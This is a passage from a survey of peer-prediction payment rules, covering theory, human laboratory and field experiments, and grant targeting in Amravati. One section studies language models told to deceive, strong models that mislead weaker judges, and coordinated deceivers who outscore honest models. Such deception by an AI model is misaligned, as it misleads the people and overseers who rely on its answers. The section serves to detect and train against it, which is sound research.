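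The correlated agreement mechanism in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) solves this. It keeps the same three steps but counts two reports as agreeing whenever their entry in the table is positive. A 1 and a 2 now count as agreement, so honest agents earn 0.28 and would gain nothing by merging the two grades.

Whatever the agents do, their expected payment is the sum of some of the entries in the table. If they report honestly, the sum includes exactly the positive entries, so it is as large as possible. If an agent ignores the signal, the sum includes whole columns or none, and every column adds up to zero, so the expected payment is zero. The mechanism is therefore "informed truthful", meaning that no strategy pays more than honesty and every strategy that ignores the signal pays less.

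But honesty need not be strictly best. In the example, an agent who merges 1 and 2 also does as well as an honest one, because their rows have the same pattern of signs. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for honesty to be strictly best, which is that no two rows and no two columns share a pattern. Five ordered grades meet this condition if each is positively correlated only with itself and its neighbours.

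Shnayder and colleagues checked these conditions on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. Simple agreement was safe for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more. Correlated agreement gave a strict incentive to report truthfully, except against some relabellings of the grades, for about half of the 104 questions.

The principal needs to know the sign of the correlation between each pair of answers, but not its strength. It can also learn the signs for each half of the questions from the reports on the other half. Agents gain nothing by distorting the signs, since honest reports combined with the correct signs give the highest payment. With a limited number of questions this guarantee is only approximate, and the number of questions needed for a given precision grows no faster than the cube of the number of possible answers.

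### Paying for information

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, propose a more general principle, which is to pay each agent for the mutual information between its reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much one report reveals about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}.$$

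The mutual information between two agents' reports is zero if the reports are independent. In the example with two equally likely answers and signals that are right 80% of the time, it is 0.096 bits when both agents report honestly.

An agent who misreports garbles its signal by changing it according to a fixed or random rule. By the data processing inequality, garbling cannot raise mutual information. For example, if one agent reverses a random tenth of its reports, the mutual information falls from 0.096 to 0.061 bits. Honesty is therefore optimal however the peer turns signals into reports, not only when the peer is honest. If the peer ignores its signals, though, every strategy earns zero.

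Kong and Schoenebeck show that the single-question method, the Bayesian truth serum and the rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh all fit this framework. But the principal sees only the reports, not the probabilities in the formula. The expected value of any payment based on a fixed number of questions is a polynomial in those probabilities, while the formula contains a logarithm, which is not a polynomial. A principal who estimates mutual information from the reports therefore gets an exact guarantee of honesty only in the limit of infinitely many questions.

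### A payment that needs only a few questions

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, removes this obstacle with a different measure of information, based on the determinant of a matrix. The rule has three steps:

1. Split the questions that both agents answered into two groups, each with at least as many questions as there are possible answers.
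2. For each group, make a table that counts how often each pair of reports occurs.
3. Compute the determinant of each table, and pay the product of the two.

With two possible answers, the determinant is

$$(\text{both high}) \times (\text{both low}) - (\text{only the first high}) \times (\text{only the second high}).$$

Suppose there are four projects, two in each group. A group's determinant is 1 if both agents rate the same project high and the other low, and −1 if each rates a different project high and the other low. Otherwise it is 0, so an agent who always gives the same answer earns nothing.

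The expected payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the underlying probabilities. In the example, this determinant is 0.34² − 0.16² = 0.09, and honest agents earn 0.0324 points on average. Garbling the reports multiplies the determinant by a number between −1 and 1, which equals −1 or 1 only if the agent relabels the answers consistently. An agent who reverses a random tenth of its reports multiplies the determinant by 0.8 and the expected payment by 0.64.

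Honesty is thus a dominant strategy as far as the payment is concerned, and the principal needs no prior knowledge, not even of whether the agents' tastes are similar or opposed. If they are opposed, both determinants tend to be negative, so their product is still positive. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) generalises the approach to other polynomial measures of information.

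The proof assumes that the questions look alike in advance and that each agent uses the same strategy on all of them. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (Kong, 2026) describes a newer result that allows an agent to plan all its answers together. Honesty is still optimal as long as the other agents treat every question alike.

A further weakness is that the determinant can be zero even when the reports are related. With three grades, this happens if the probabilities an agent assigns to its peer's reports after seeing the middle grade are exactly the average of those it would assign after seeing each of the other two. The expected payment is then zero, even for honest work.

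### How many questions are necessary

Two papers from 2026 show that the determinant rule cannot be improved much. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) studies questions with two answers. It looks for payments whose average neither agent can raise by garbling their reports, whatever the probabilities, and whose average is zero when the reports are unrelated. With three or fewer shared questions, only a payment that always averages zero meets these conditions. With four or five, the determinant payment is the only other one that does, apart from rescaling. With six, other payments also meet them.

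Kong then proved that, with n possible answers, 2n shared questions are necessary and sufficient. With a ten-point scale, two reviewers must share 20 proposals, far more than the five that each applicant might review in total. If one agent rates on a five-star scale and the other only says yes or no, no rule of this kind can reward the agent who has more options, however many questions they share.

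Rules that assume more need fewer questions. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works with one shared question because it assumes that honest reports tend to agree. Kong gives a four-question rule for any number of answers, but it protects only against relabelling, ignoring the signal, and mixtures of the two, so it does not cover merging neighbouring grades. Aznag and colleagues let the number of questions vary at random. One of their rules, based on the quadratic scoring rule, needs fewer than three questions on average, but the number has no upper limit.

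### Agreeing on something easier to observe

All these guarantees assume that an agent either uses its impression of quality or ignores the project. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, object that agents can also coordinate on something easy to observe, such as an essay's length.

Suppose half of all proposals are longer than ten pages, and every reviewer reports high for exactly those. Two reviewers' reports then always match on the same proposal and match half the time on different proposals. The rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh pays them 0.50, compared with 0.18 if they read the proposals and report honestly. Mutual information rises from 0.096 bits to 1 bit, and the determinant payment is almost eight times as high. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because page length is new information, not a garbled version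 of the agent's impression.

If page length is unrelated to quality, a reviewer who is the only one to base reports on length earns nothing, so the strategy requires coordination. But once everyone else has switched to it, an honest reviewer earns nothing.

Shnayder and colleagues reply that agents have no reason to switch to reporting another feature if reporting their honest impressions of quality would earn them more. This condition may hold when quality is obvious, but it is least likely to hold for proposals that experts find hard to judge.

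Gao and colleagues prefer to check a random sample of reports against a trusted evaluator. The principal pays for agreement with the evaluator on those reports and pays a fixed amount for the rest. They show that this method gives stronger incentives than a large set of peer-prediction rules that also use such checks, while needing less access to the truth. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the scale required.

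The cost depends on how large a bonus the principal can offer. If the evaluator is also right 80% of the time, an honest reviewer agrees with the evaluator 68% of the time and a guesser agrees 50% of the time. If the evaluator checks 5% of reports, a bonus of about 556 dollars for agreement makes it worthwhile for a reviewer to do 5 dollars' worth of reading. The average cost is 19 dollars per report, plus the evaluator's time. Coordinating on page length does not help reviewers, because the evaluator does not take part.

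### Noisy payments and attitudes to risk

Even when honesty gives the highest average score, it may not be the best choice for an agent with a different goal. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows this for a version of correlated agreement that uses the same questions twice. Suppose two agents evaluate the same two projects. An agent gains a point for each project on which the reports agree, and loses a point each time its report on one project matches the peer's report on the other. If signals are right 80% of the time and the peer is honest, an honest agent scores 2 in 23% of cases, −2 in 5%, and 0 otherwise. An agent who always says high scores exactly 0, because it loses every point gained on one project on the other. An agent who only needs to avoid a negative score should therefore always say high.

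The determinant payment is noisier. If reading four proposals takes $20 worth of time, the principal must pay about $617 per point. An honest agent receives $617 in 5.6% of cases, owes $617 in 2.4%, and gets nothing in 92%. More questions reduce the noise. When each question has two possible answers, Aznag and colleagues derive the version of this payment that varies least for any fixed number of questions.

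Zhang and colleagues look for rules that work whatever an agent's attitude to risk. They require that an agent whose peer is honest be at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. Honesty is then optimal for anyone who prefers more points to fewer, including a student who cares only about passing.

The principal can make any truthful rule with bounded scores meet this standard by running a lottery in which an agent's score sets their chance of winning a fixed prize. Since an agent either wins the prize or doesn't, everyone prefers a higher chance of winning. In the example with two projects, if scores of −2, 0 and 2 become chances of 0, 50% and 100%, an honest agent wins 59% of the time and an agent who always says high wins 50%.

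The lottery adds noise to the payment. When the score is the share of 100 questions on which two agents agree, a single lottery makes the payment one-tenth as responsive to effort, relative to its random variation. Zhang and colleagues restore part of the lost responsiveness by splitting the questions into groups, running a lottery for each group and averaging the results.

For questions with two answers, they also propose enforced agreement, which needs no lottery. The principal fixes in advance how many high reports to count, for example five out of ten. If an agent reports high on seven questions, the principal changes two of those reports, chosen at random, to low, and then pays for simple agreement. An agent who always reports high therefore ends up with random answers. The rule meets the new standard if honest reports are positively related, but not in general when there are more than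 two answers.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with 50 agents and 500 tasks, based on real judgements of chemical compounds. Combining enforced agreement with a bonus for scores above a threshold achieved a given level of effort at lower cost than the other rules they tested.

### Impressions finer than the permitted answers

A reviewer's impression of a proposal is usually finer than "high" or "low". *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models it as a number, the sum of the proposal's quality and the reviewer's own error. Both have mean 0 and the same variance. The principal asks the reviewer to report "high" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold.

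Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and the principal pays for simple agreement. A reviewer with an impression of 0.11 should report high, but thinks there is only a 48% chance that a peer will do so, and therefore reports low. As other borderline reviewers do the same, the effective threshold rises, which gives slightly more favourable reviewers the same reason to report low, until everyone does. Only a threshold of exactly 0 avoids this, and any small error starts the process.

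The rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh and the determinant rule can prevent this slide into blind agreement. But Frongillo and colleagues find that these rules often have only one stable threshold, which depends on how impressions are distributed. A funder could not make "high" mean the top tenth of proposals just by announcing it. Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high, under a version of correlated agreement, and converting it to two categories afterwards. This gives the principal more thresholds to choose from.

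### Paying for rankings

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) ask agents only for a ranking, however detailed their impressions are. For every pair of items, an agent gains a point if a peer ranks the two in the same order and loses a point otherwise. Five proposals form ten pairs, so two identical rankings earn 10 points each. Swapping two adjacent proposals in one ranking reduces each score to 8.

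Simple agreement works here because both orders of two proposals are equally likely in advance. An agent who thinks A is better than B should therefore expect that a peer is more likely to agree than disagree. This need not hold for grades, where a reviewer who dislikes a proposal may still expect most others to call it good.

Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting meets the stochastic dominance standard if the other agents are honest. Repeatedly swapping adjacent items that are in the wrong order turns any false ranking into the honest one. Each swap corrects one comparison and improves the distribution of scores. The result also covers reports that name only the best few items or sort items into tiers of fixed size. If agents rank different subsets, the principal should compare each agent with one random peer, because adding up comparisons with several peers can break the guarantee.

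The proof assumes that the items look alike before anyone evaluates them and that every agent's impressions favour the true order. Standard statistical models of rankings satisfy the second condition. In simulations with two such models, honest rankings had the better distribution of scores throughout. When people ranked ten kinds of sushi, their actual rankings usually scored better than random ones, but not at every score level.

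The first condition is doubtful in a small research field. If everyone knows that A is famous, a reviewer who privately prefers B's proposal may still expect others to rank A first. The payment then rewards following A's reputation.

Agents could also all submit the same fixed ranking. Chen and colleagues prevent this by labelling the items differently for each agent, so that agents who all follow the order on their lists submit different rankings. They acknowledge that this fails if agents can see another feature to coordinate on, such as the authors' institutions.

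### When the reviewers are also candidates

Suppose a candidate ranks five rivals and expects a peer to agree with each of its pairwise comparisons with probability 0.68. An honest ranking earns 3.6 points on average. Moving the strongest rival from first to last place reverses four comparisons and lowers the average score by 2.88 points. If the lie improves the candidate's own chance of a prize by an amount worth 20 dollars, a payment of about 7 dollars per point is enough to deter it. An honest candidate then earns about 25 dollars on average.

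But if every candidate reverses its whole ranking, they all earn as much as they would by being honest, and a principal who trusts the rankings picks one of the worst candidates. Weak candidates therefore have a motive to prefer the reversed rankings. As with single reports, a jury or a ranking-based mechanism removes that motive.

Ordinal agreement thus gives reviewers a reason to rank honestly, but the principal still needs a rule that combines the rankings and selects a winner. It may want to give more weight to reliable reviewers, and Kong shows that determinant payments can identify them without ground truth if there are enough questions and reviewers' errors are independent. But the principal has to compute the weights for a candidate's peer value without using that candidate's reports. Otherwise the candidate could improve its chances by agreeing with the reviewers who favour it.

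## Laboratory and online experiments, with people and with language models

The theory assumes that candidates mark down their rivals when this helps them win, and that well-designed payments can make people report honestly. Both assumptions are hard to test in practice, because outsiders seldom know what a reporter saw or thought. In an experiment, researchers can decide what each participant sees, or have an impartial judge assess the same work. The drawback is that participants usually compete for small sums against people they barely know.

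### Stuffing envelopes for a prize

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students prepare letters for 30 minutes in groups of eight. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds to print, address by hand and put in an envelope. The students then counted one another's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each pile on a scale from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. The researchers also hired a US Postal Service letter carrier with no stake in the results to count the envelopes and judge whether they could be delivered.

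Students earned one dollar per envelope, multiplied by the quality rating. Under the piece rate there was no prize. In the two tournaments, the student with the highest quality-adjusted output also won 25 dollars. One tournament used only the supervisor's assessment, and the other used the average of the assessments by the supervisor and the seven peers. A fourth group had peer assessments but no prize. Its results did not differ significantly from those under the ordinary piece rate, so the researchers combined the two.

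| Average per student | Piece rate | Tournament, supervisor decides | Tournament, peers' assessments count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes produced | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Quality-adjusted output, by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Quality-adjusted output, by the peers | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

When only the supervisor decided, the prize raised production by about one envelope per student (p = 0.06). When peers had a say, students produced 2.5 fewer envelopes than when only the supervisor decided, and also fewer than under the piece rate. Their peers then credited them with two fewer quality-adjusted envelopes than the letter carrier did.

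Carpenter and colleagues conclude that students worked less because they expected sabotage. Only 60% of students in the tournament with peer assessments expected their peers to count correctly, compared with 88% of all students. Those who expected a correct count produced 4.7 more quality-adjusted envelopes, and the effect of the treatment disappeared once the researchers controlled for these expectations. But students reported their expectations at the end of the session, and some may have become suspicious because they had just undercounted others' output themselves. Expectations may therefore explain less of the drop in effort than it appears.

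The sabotage was mostly moderate. A student who cared only about winning would have reported zero envelopes for every rival, yet only 9 of about 280 peer counts were zero. Students mainly undercounted rivals who had produced more than they had, making a rival who was four envelopes ahead appear three ahead. They distorted the quality ratings more readily, underrating even rivals who had produced the same number of envelopes. If this pattern carries over to grant review, a funder should expect more distortion in scores for promise or originality than in answers to factual questions.

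In the tournament decided by the supervisor, peer assessments had no effect on anyone's pay, but students still rated their rivals' output about one envelope lower than the letter carrier did. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that this was an emotional response to competition, and estimate that it accounts for 47% of the sabotage in the other tournament. The evidence for this effect is weak (p = 0.09), but if it is real, an impartial rule, which removes the incentive to lie, would remove only about half of the distortion.

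Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) reached the same conclusion about effort in the published version, which Olckers and Walsh list with 224 participants.

*Use and Design of Peer Evaluations for Bonus Allocations* reports an experiment on a possible remedy, in which team members evaluate everyone but themselves and the evaluations are used to set the team's bonuses. The evaluations helped when a formula turned them into bonuses, but when managers had discretion, their own biases offset the benefit. A principal who uses such evaluations therefore does better to commit to a rule, as mechanism design theory assumes.

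### Artists who review their competitors

Preparing letters, the task in the envelope experiment, leaves little room for disagreement about merit. Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, studied a task where quality is much harder to judge. One of the researchers describes the design in *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* (The Conversation). In each round, 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. Each participant then scored three images by others from 0 to 10, without knowing who had made them, and the exhibitions displayed the images with high scores.

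In one treatment, every displayed image earned its author a fixed reward. In the competitive treatment, authors whose images were displayed shared the reward, so a reviewer who had chosen the same exhibition as an author gained if that author's image was not displayed. Some reviewers responded by giving such competitors lower scores. Reviewers also agreed with one another less than they did without competition.

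To test whether this affected the quality of selection, the researchers collected 23,627 independent ratings of the images from 620 online workers. The images became more varied and innovative under competition, but not significantly more creative on average. Reviewers also rejected more images, raising the rejection rate by 20% according to RealKM's *Brain power* (2016). They rejected more good images as well as more bad ones, so the average quality of the displayed images did not improve.

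Competition made the reviews less fair without making the exhibitions measurably worse. It mainly hurt people who submitted good images and had a rival as reviewer. An organiser could protect them by giving each image only to reviewers who had submitted to a different exhibition, provided that each exhibition had its own fixed reward. Dividing grant applications into separate pools works the same way.

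The online workers' ratings are a less certain standard than the letter carrier's count, because there is no independent fact about how creative an image is. The ratings show what people without a stake thought of the images. The reviewers also did not know whose work they were scoring, whereas in a small research field a reviewer may recognise a proposal's author and have a much longer history with them.

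### A peer-prediction game with candy

To test whether peer prediction produces honest reports, researchers need to know what each reporter observed. In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) therefore assigned each participant's observations. They had 1,988 workers in the United States play a game about Halloween through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks.

In each round, the players visit a house that is equally likely to be of type A or type B. Each player privately receives one piece of candy, either M&M's or gummy bears. The probability of M&M's is 0.2 at a type A house and 0.7 at a type B house. A clown asks all the players which candy they received and pays them according to their answers. Players kept the same partners for 20 or 30 rounds and could not talk, but they saw a summary of the others' earlier reports. They received one dollar for taking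 part, plus their average reward per round.

The first payment rule compared each player's report with that of one randomly chosen partner. If both reported M&M's, each received $1.50, and if both reported gummy bears, each received $1.20. If the reports differed, the player who reported M&M's received $0.10 and the other $0.30. Honesty was an equilibrium. For example, a player who had received gummy bears and expected honest partners would earn $0.90 on average by reporting them and $0.57 by reporting M&M's. But three players who always reported M&M's would earn $1.50 each in every round, compared with an average of $0.91 if all were honest.

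Gao and colleagues tried three further rules to make such uninformative equilibria harder to reach or less attractive.

| Payment rule | Players | Average reward if all are honest | Main uninformative equilibrium | Share of games in it at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement pays most, especially on M&M's | 3 | $0.91 | All report M&M's, for $1.50 each | 46% |
| Agreement pays equally on either candy | 3 | $0.98 | All report gummy bears, for $1.50 each | 36% |
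| Anyone can gain by breaking full agreement | 4 | $0.90 | Three report one candy for $1.50 each, and one reports the other for $0.90 | under 5% |
| Full agreement pays little | 4 | $0.50 | All report M&M's, for $0.15 each | under 2% |

Under the second rule, agreeing on M&M's would have paid just as well, but gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of all candy. In a survey after the game, many players explained that they had noticed this and used it to coordinate.

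The last two rules prevented most groups from settling on a single answer, but no game under either rule reached the honest equilibrium. Under the first two rules, about 5% of games or fewer did. More than half of the players under the third rule used a strategy close to random reporting, perhaps because they could not work out which strategy would pay. Making dishonest equilibria unattractive was not enough to lead players to the honest one.

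For comparison, other workers played alone for a flat 0.90 dollars per round. Two-thirds of them were honest in every round, even though lying would not have reduced their pay. Under the first, third and fourth payment rules, only 15% to 20% of players were honest in every round, so peer prediction seems to have made honesty less common.

The workers on flat pay did not see anyone else's reports, so seeing how others behaved may account for part of the difference. Players in the other groups also played many rounds with the same partners, which makes coordination easier than it would be for reviewers who meet once. Gao and colleagues suggest random rematching as a next step.

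They also point out that honesty required no effort here, since players only had to say which candy they had. Peer prediction is meant for tasks like reading a proposal, where a flat payment gives people no reason to do the work. The experiment cannot show which scheme would produce better reports for such tasks. It also did not test the rules that compare answers across many questions, under which players who always give the same answer earn nothing.

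### Results that favour the mechanisms

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 mechanisms and finds the evidence that they improve honesty "sparse and generally weak". Most of the favourable results are for the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, participants said which names and terms they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Some received a flat payment, while others were told that honest answers would earn the most and were paid according to the truth serum. The second group claimed to recognise fewer invented items. In some experiments, participants also earned money for every item they claimed to recognise, which gave them a reason to lie. The truth serum treatment removed almost all of the resulting exaggeration.

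The researchers also asked people what share of their earnings they would donate. People whose donations were real gave 44%, while those who answered hypothetically said 77%. With the truth serum treatment, hypothetical answers fell to 47%. Barrage and Lee found a smaller effect when students voted on a donation to a public good. If the donation was real, 40% were in favour, compared with 81% if it was hypothetical. The treatment lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, about as much as warning students that people tend to overstate their generosity.

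Lehmann objects that most of these studies test the effect of telling participants that honesty pays, rather than the effect of the payment rule itself. Participants do not learn how the scores work, so they may simply believe the researchers, and the same statement might work even if no truth serum were used. The statement is also not strictly true, because honesty is only guaranteed to pay if others are honest and the assumptions of the theory hold.

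One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments partly answers this objection. Participants were not told that honesty pays but saw their scores after each question, and they claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. In a later study by Frank and colleagues, participants reported coin flips and dice rolls and earned more for reporting certain results. Telling them that honesty pays reduced exaggeration, but showing them their scores added little.

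Two other studies explained the basic features of a related mechanism, the peer truth serum, to their participants. One involved peer grading in a real class, and the other had online workers report on themselves. Both found small but significant improvements in the quality of reports, though Lehmann notes it is unclear whether participants understood the mechanism.

A simpler approach is reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned 1,284 online participants to one of three payment schemes for ten forecasting tasks. Those paid for predicting the forecasts of expert forecasters were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay, and almost as accurate as those paid for predicting the actual outcomes. They also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for predicting outcomes, so this experiment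 does show an effect on effort.

However, the expert forecasters were a separate group whose payments depended on actual outcomes. Participants could reasonably treat the experts' forecasts as a stand-in for the truth, and they could not coordinate with the experts on an easy answer. Lehmann doubts that the scheme would work as well between two ordinary groups that predict each other. The result is better evidence for checking reports against a trusted evaluator than for comparing peers' reports with each other.

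In most of the favourable studies, people could not see how to exploit the payment rule, whereas Gao and colleagues showed their players the exact payoffs. Grant applicants would probably be more like Gao's players, because a funder would have to publish its rules and applicants with a large grant at stake would have a strong motive to study them.

### Language models as reporters

Researchers have begun to use peer prediction on language models, partly because people find it hard to check the answers of very capable models. A common alternative is to have a second model grade the answers, but a strong model may be able to mislead a weaker judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) instead measures how much one model's answer helps to predict another's.

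Several models, the participants, answer the same question. A further model, the expert, can be much weaker and does not grade anything. It estimates how likely participant t's answer is, first without help and then after reading participant s's answer. A language model can do this even for long texts, because it assigns a probability to each successive piece of text. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers and $P_j$ stands for the probabilities of expert j, participant s earns

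$$\ln P_j(A_t \mid A_s) - \ln P_j(A_t).$$

If the expert gives t's answer a probability of 0.2 without seeing s's answer and 0.5 after reading it, s earns ln 2.5, or about 0.92 points. If s's answer is misleading and the probability falls to 0.1, s loses about 0.69 points. The procedure repeats this for all pairs of participants and all experts and adds up the scores. If the expert's probabilities are correct, the average score for a pair is the mutual information between the two answers, which is the quantity Kong and Schoenebeck proposed to reward.

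Qiu and colleagues first tested whether the scores can make a model more truthful. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer-prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on the grades of a judge with 7 billion parameters. The researchers used the known answers to the questions only to measure the result.

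They also tested whether the scores can distinguish honest participants from deceptive ones. In each test, they used copies of the same model as participants and instructed some of them to deceive. Judges did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

Qiu and colleagues explain that an expert that can solve a question alone learns little from another participant's answer. A weak expert depends on that answer, so an honest answer helps it more and a deceptive answer harms it more. A larger expert can therefore make the method worse. The table shows the correlation between the scores and the correctness of the answers, for participants with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

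| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

All these correlations are low, partly because an answer is either right or wrong while the scores vary continuously. With the largest expert, higher scores tended to go with wrong answers, and the largest judge did better than any of the peer-prediction experts. Peer prediction is therefore most useful when no capable and trustworthy judge exists. Qiu and colleagues recommend choosing the expert by trying several on questions with known answers, so in practice the method still needs some ground truth.

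Factors other than size also matter. In a separate test with one honest and one deceptive copy of a model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models. An expert with 0.5 billion parameters reached 80% with participants of 7 billion, as the explanation predicts, but an expert with 7 billion parameters did equally well with participants of 1.5 billion.

The correlation between average scores and average accuracy also varied widely by subject. It was about 0.8 in mathematics and biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The method thus works best in subjects where answers are relatively easy to check by other means.

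### Deceptive majorities and the limits of the theorem

Peer prediction rewards answers that help predict other answers, so it can go wrong when many participants deceive in the same way. In one test with four participants and an expert with 7 billion parameters, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. A much smaller expert handled multiple deceivers better, though its results with three were mixed. Qiu and colleagues found that the method could detect deception even when honest and deceptive participants were equally numerous and came from different model families, so it does more than reward similarity to the majority.

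Their first theorem states that honesty by all participants and experts is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected payoff. It assumes that all of them share the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is. This is doubtful for models with different training data, so a second theorem allows beliefs to differ, as long as they come from the same distribution and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough participants and experts. With n participants and m experts, it is sufficient that

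$$m, n \ge \frac{16(I_0 + L_0)}{\epsilon} \ln\left(\frac{I_0 + L_0}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and $L_0$ limits how much beliefs can differ. ε is the most that anyone can gain by deviating from honesty, δ is the probability that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. With four possible answers, $I_0 = L_0 = 1$, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 each of participants and experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so the theorem does not explain its success, although that success is encouraging evidence about the method.

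Both theorems also concern agents that try to maximise their scores. In the tests of deception, the models had no information about the scores and gained nothing from them, and most deceived because they were instructed to. These tests show that the score can detect some kinds of deception, but not that it would discourage a model from deceiving. Qiu and colleagues found similar results with a model that had become deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, which is more realistic than following an instruction to deceive. The training experiment comes closer to testing incentives, since the scores shaped what the model learned. But it started from a set of existing answers, so the model could not try new ones and learn which of them exploit the score. The experiment also did not have several models learn together, which is how they might come to coordinate on an uninformative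 equilibrium.

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses Kong's determinant score, which does not assume shared beliefs and in theory makes truthful answers a dominant strategy. But the score requires a fixed set of possible answers and several similar questions, so it suits classification better than the long free-form answers that Qiu and colleagues study.

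## Field experiments with grants, aid and promotions

Neighbours and colleagues usually know more about one another than laboratory participants do, and they have more reasons to distort their reports. The most complete field test comes from Amravati, a city of about 550,000 people in Maharashtra, India. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked owners of very small businesses to rate their neighbours, then gave out cash grants at random to see who used them well.

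### Random grants as a test of the ratings

According to the working-paper version, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020) visited 5,573 households in nine neighbourhoods, found 1,576 with a suitable business and recruited 1,345 owners. Most were tailors, grocers, food sellers or hairdressers. They had no permanent paid staff and earned about $2.50 a day.

The researchers divided the owners into 274 groups, mostly of five near neighbours. Two-thirds of owners counted at least one other group member as a relative or close friend. Each group came to a town hall, where every owner sat behind a screen with a surveyor. The owners rated everyone in their group, including themselves, on how much a grant of 6,000 rupees (about $100) would raise that person's monthly profits. For each rating, they placed the person in one of five equal tiers of the wider community. Videos explained that an owner with high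 profits would not necessarily gain much from a grant.

A lottery then gave the grant to a third of the owners, which made it possible to test the ratings. A funder wants to know how much a grant adds to an owner's profits, but nobody can observe this for a single owner, who either receives the grant or doesn't. If only highly rated owners had received grants, their profits might have risen anyway. The lottery split the highly rated owners into winners and losers who were alike on average, so the difference in how their profits changed measures the return to the grant among highly rated owners. The same comparison works for owners with low ratings.

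The return to the grant corresponds to the value $u_i$ in the theory of peer values. The researchers' main measure is the average rating from the other members of the group, so, like a peer value, it excludes the owner's own rating.

### What the neighbours knew

On average, winning the grant raised monthly household income by 9.4% of the grant. The gain was much larger for owners whom their neighbours had ranked near the top.

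| Owners, by average rating from peers | Monthly gain in household income (% of grant) | Monthly gain in business profits (% of grant) |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom third | −7.5 | 2.5 |
| Middle third | 0.1 | 4.5 |
| Top third | 30 | 24 |
| All owners | 9.4 | 11.4 |

Returns in the bottom third were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and those in the middle third were not significantly higher. The top third gained 22 percentage points more in profits than the bottom third, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4 to 40. The neighbours clearly knew something useful, but the wide interval leaves the value of their knowledge uncertain.

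These figures rely on what owners said about their own profits. If an owner always overstates profits by the same amount, the error cancels out when the researchers compare profits before and after the grant. But owners who exaggerate in proportion to their profits would overstate their gain from the grant, and neighbours who had heard them boast might also rate them highly. Hussam and colleagues think exaggeration of this kind is unlikely to explain the result, because the ratings still predict returns after they account for each owner's initial income and profits.

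Part of the return also came from the owners' extra work. The grant increased the working week by about ten hours more in the top third than in the bottom third. Subtracting the estimated value of the owner's labour lowers the top third's return in profits only slightly, to about 23%.

In the theory of peer values, an honest rule has to ignore what agents know about themselves. Ignoring it would have made little difference in Amravati. When Hussam and colleagues add each owner's self-rating to the average, the top third's return stays at 30% measured by income and rises from 24% to 26% measured by profits. Owners had no obvious reason to boast at this stage, because nothing yet depended on the ratings. Adding ratings from more peers helped more, and accuracy kept improving up to four peers, the maximum in a group of five.

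Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the data and confirmed the main results. They also found that the ratings worked better for men than for women. Among men, the top third usually gained significantly more than the middle third, but the difference was not significant among women. Only 40% of the owners were women, so the estimates for them are less precise.

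### Peer ratings and business data

A lender could also select owners by their schooling, past profits, capital and other observable traits. The researchers used such data, including memory test scores, to predict each owner's return. They then compared the owners in the top third by this prediction with those in the top third by peer ratings.

Masetto and Ubfal found a coding error in the published comparison. For example, the program sorted owners by their predicted gain in profits instead of their predicted gain in income. Hussam and colleagues published a correction in August 2023.

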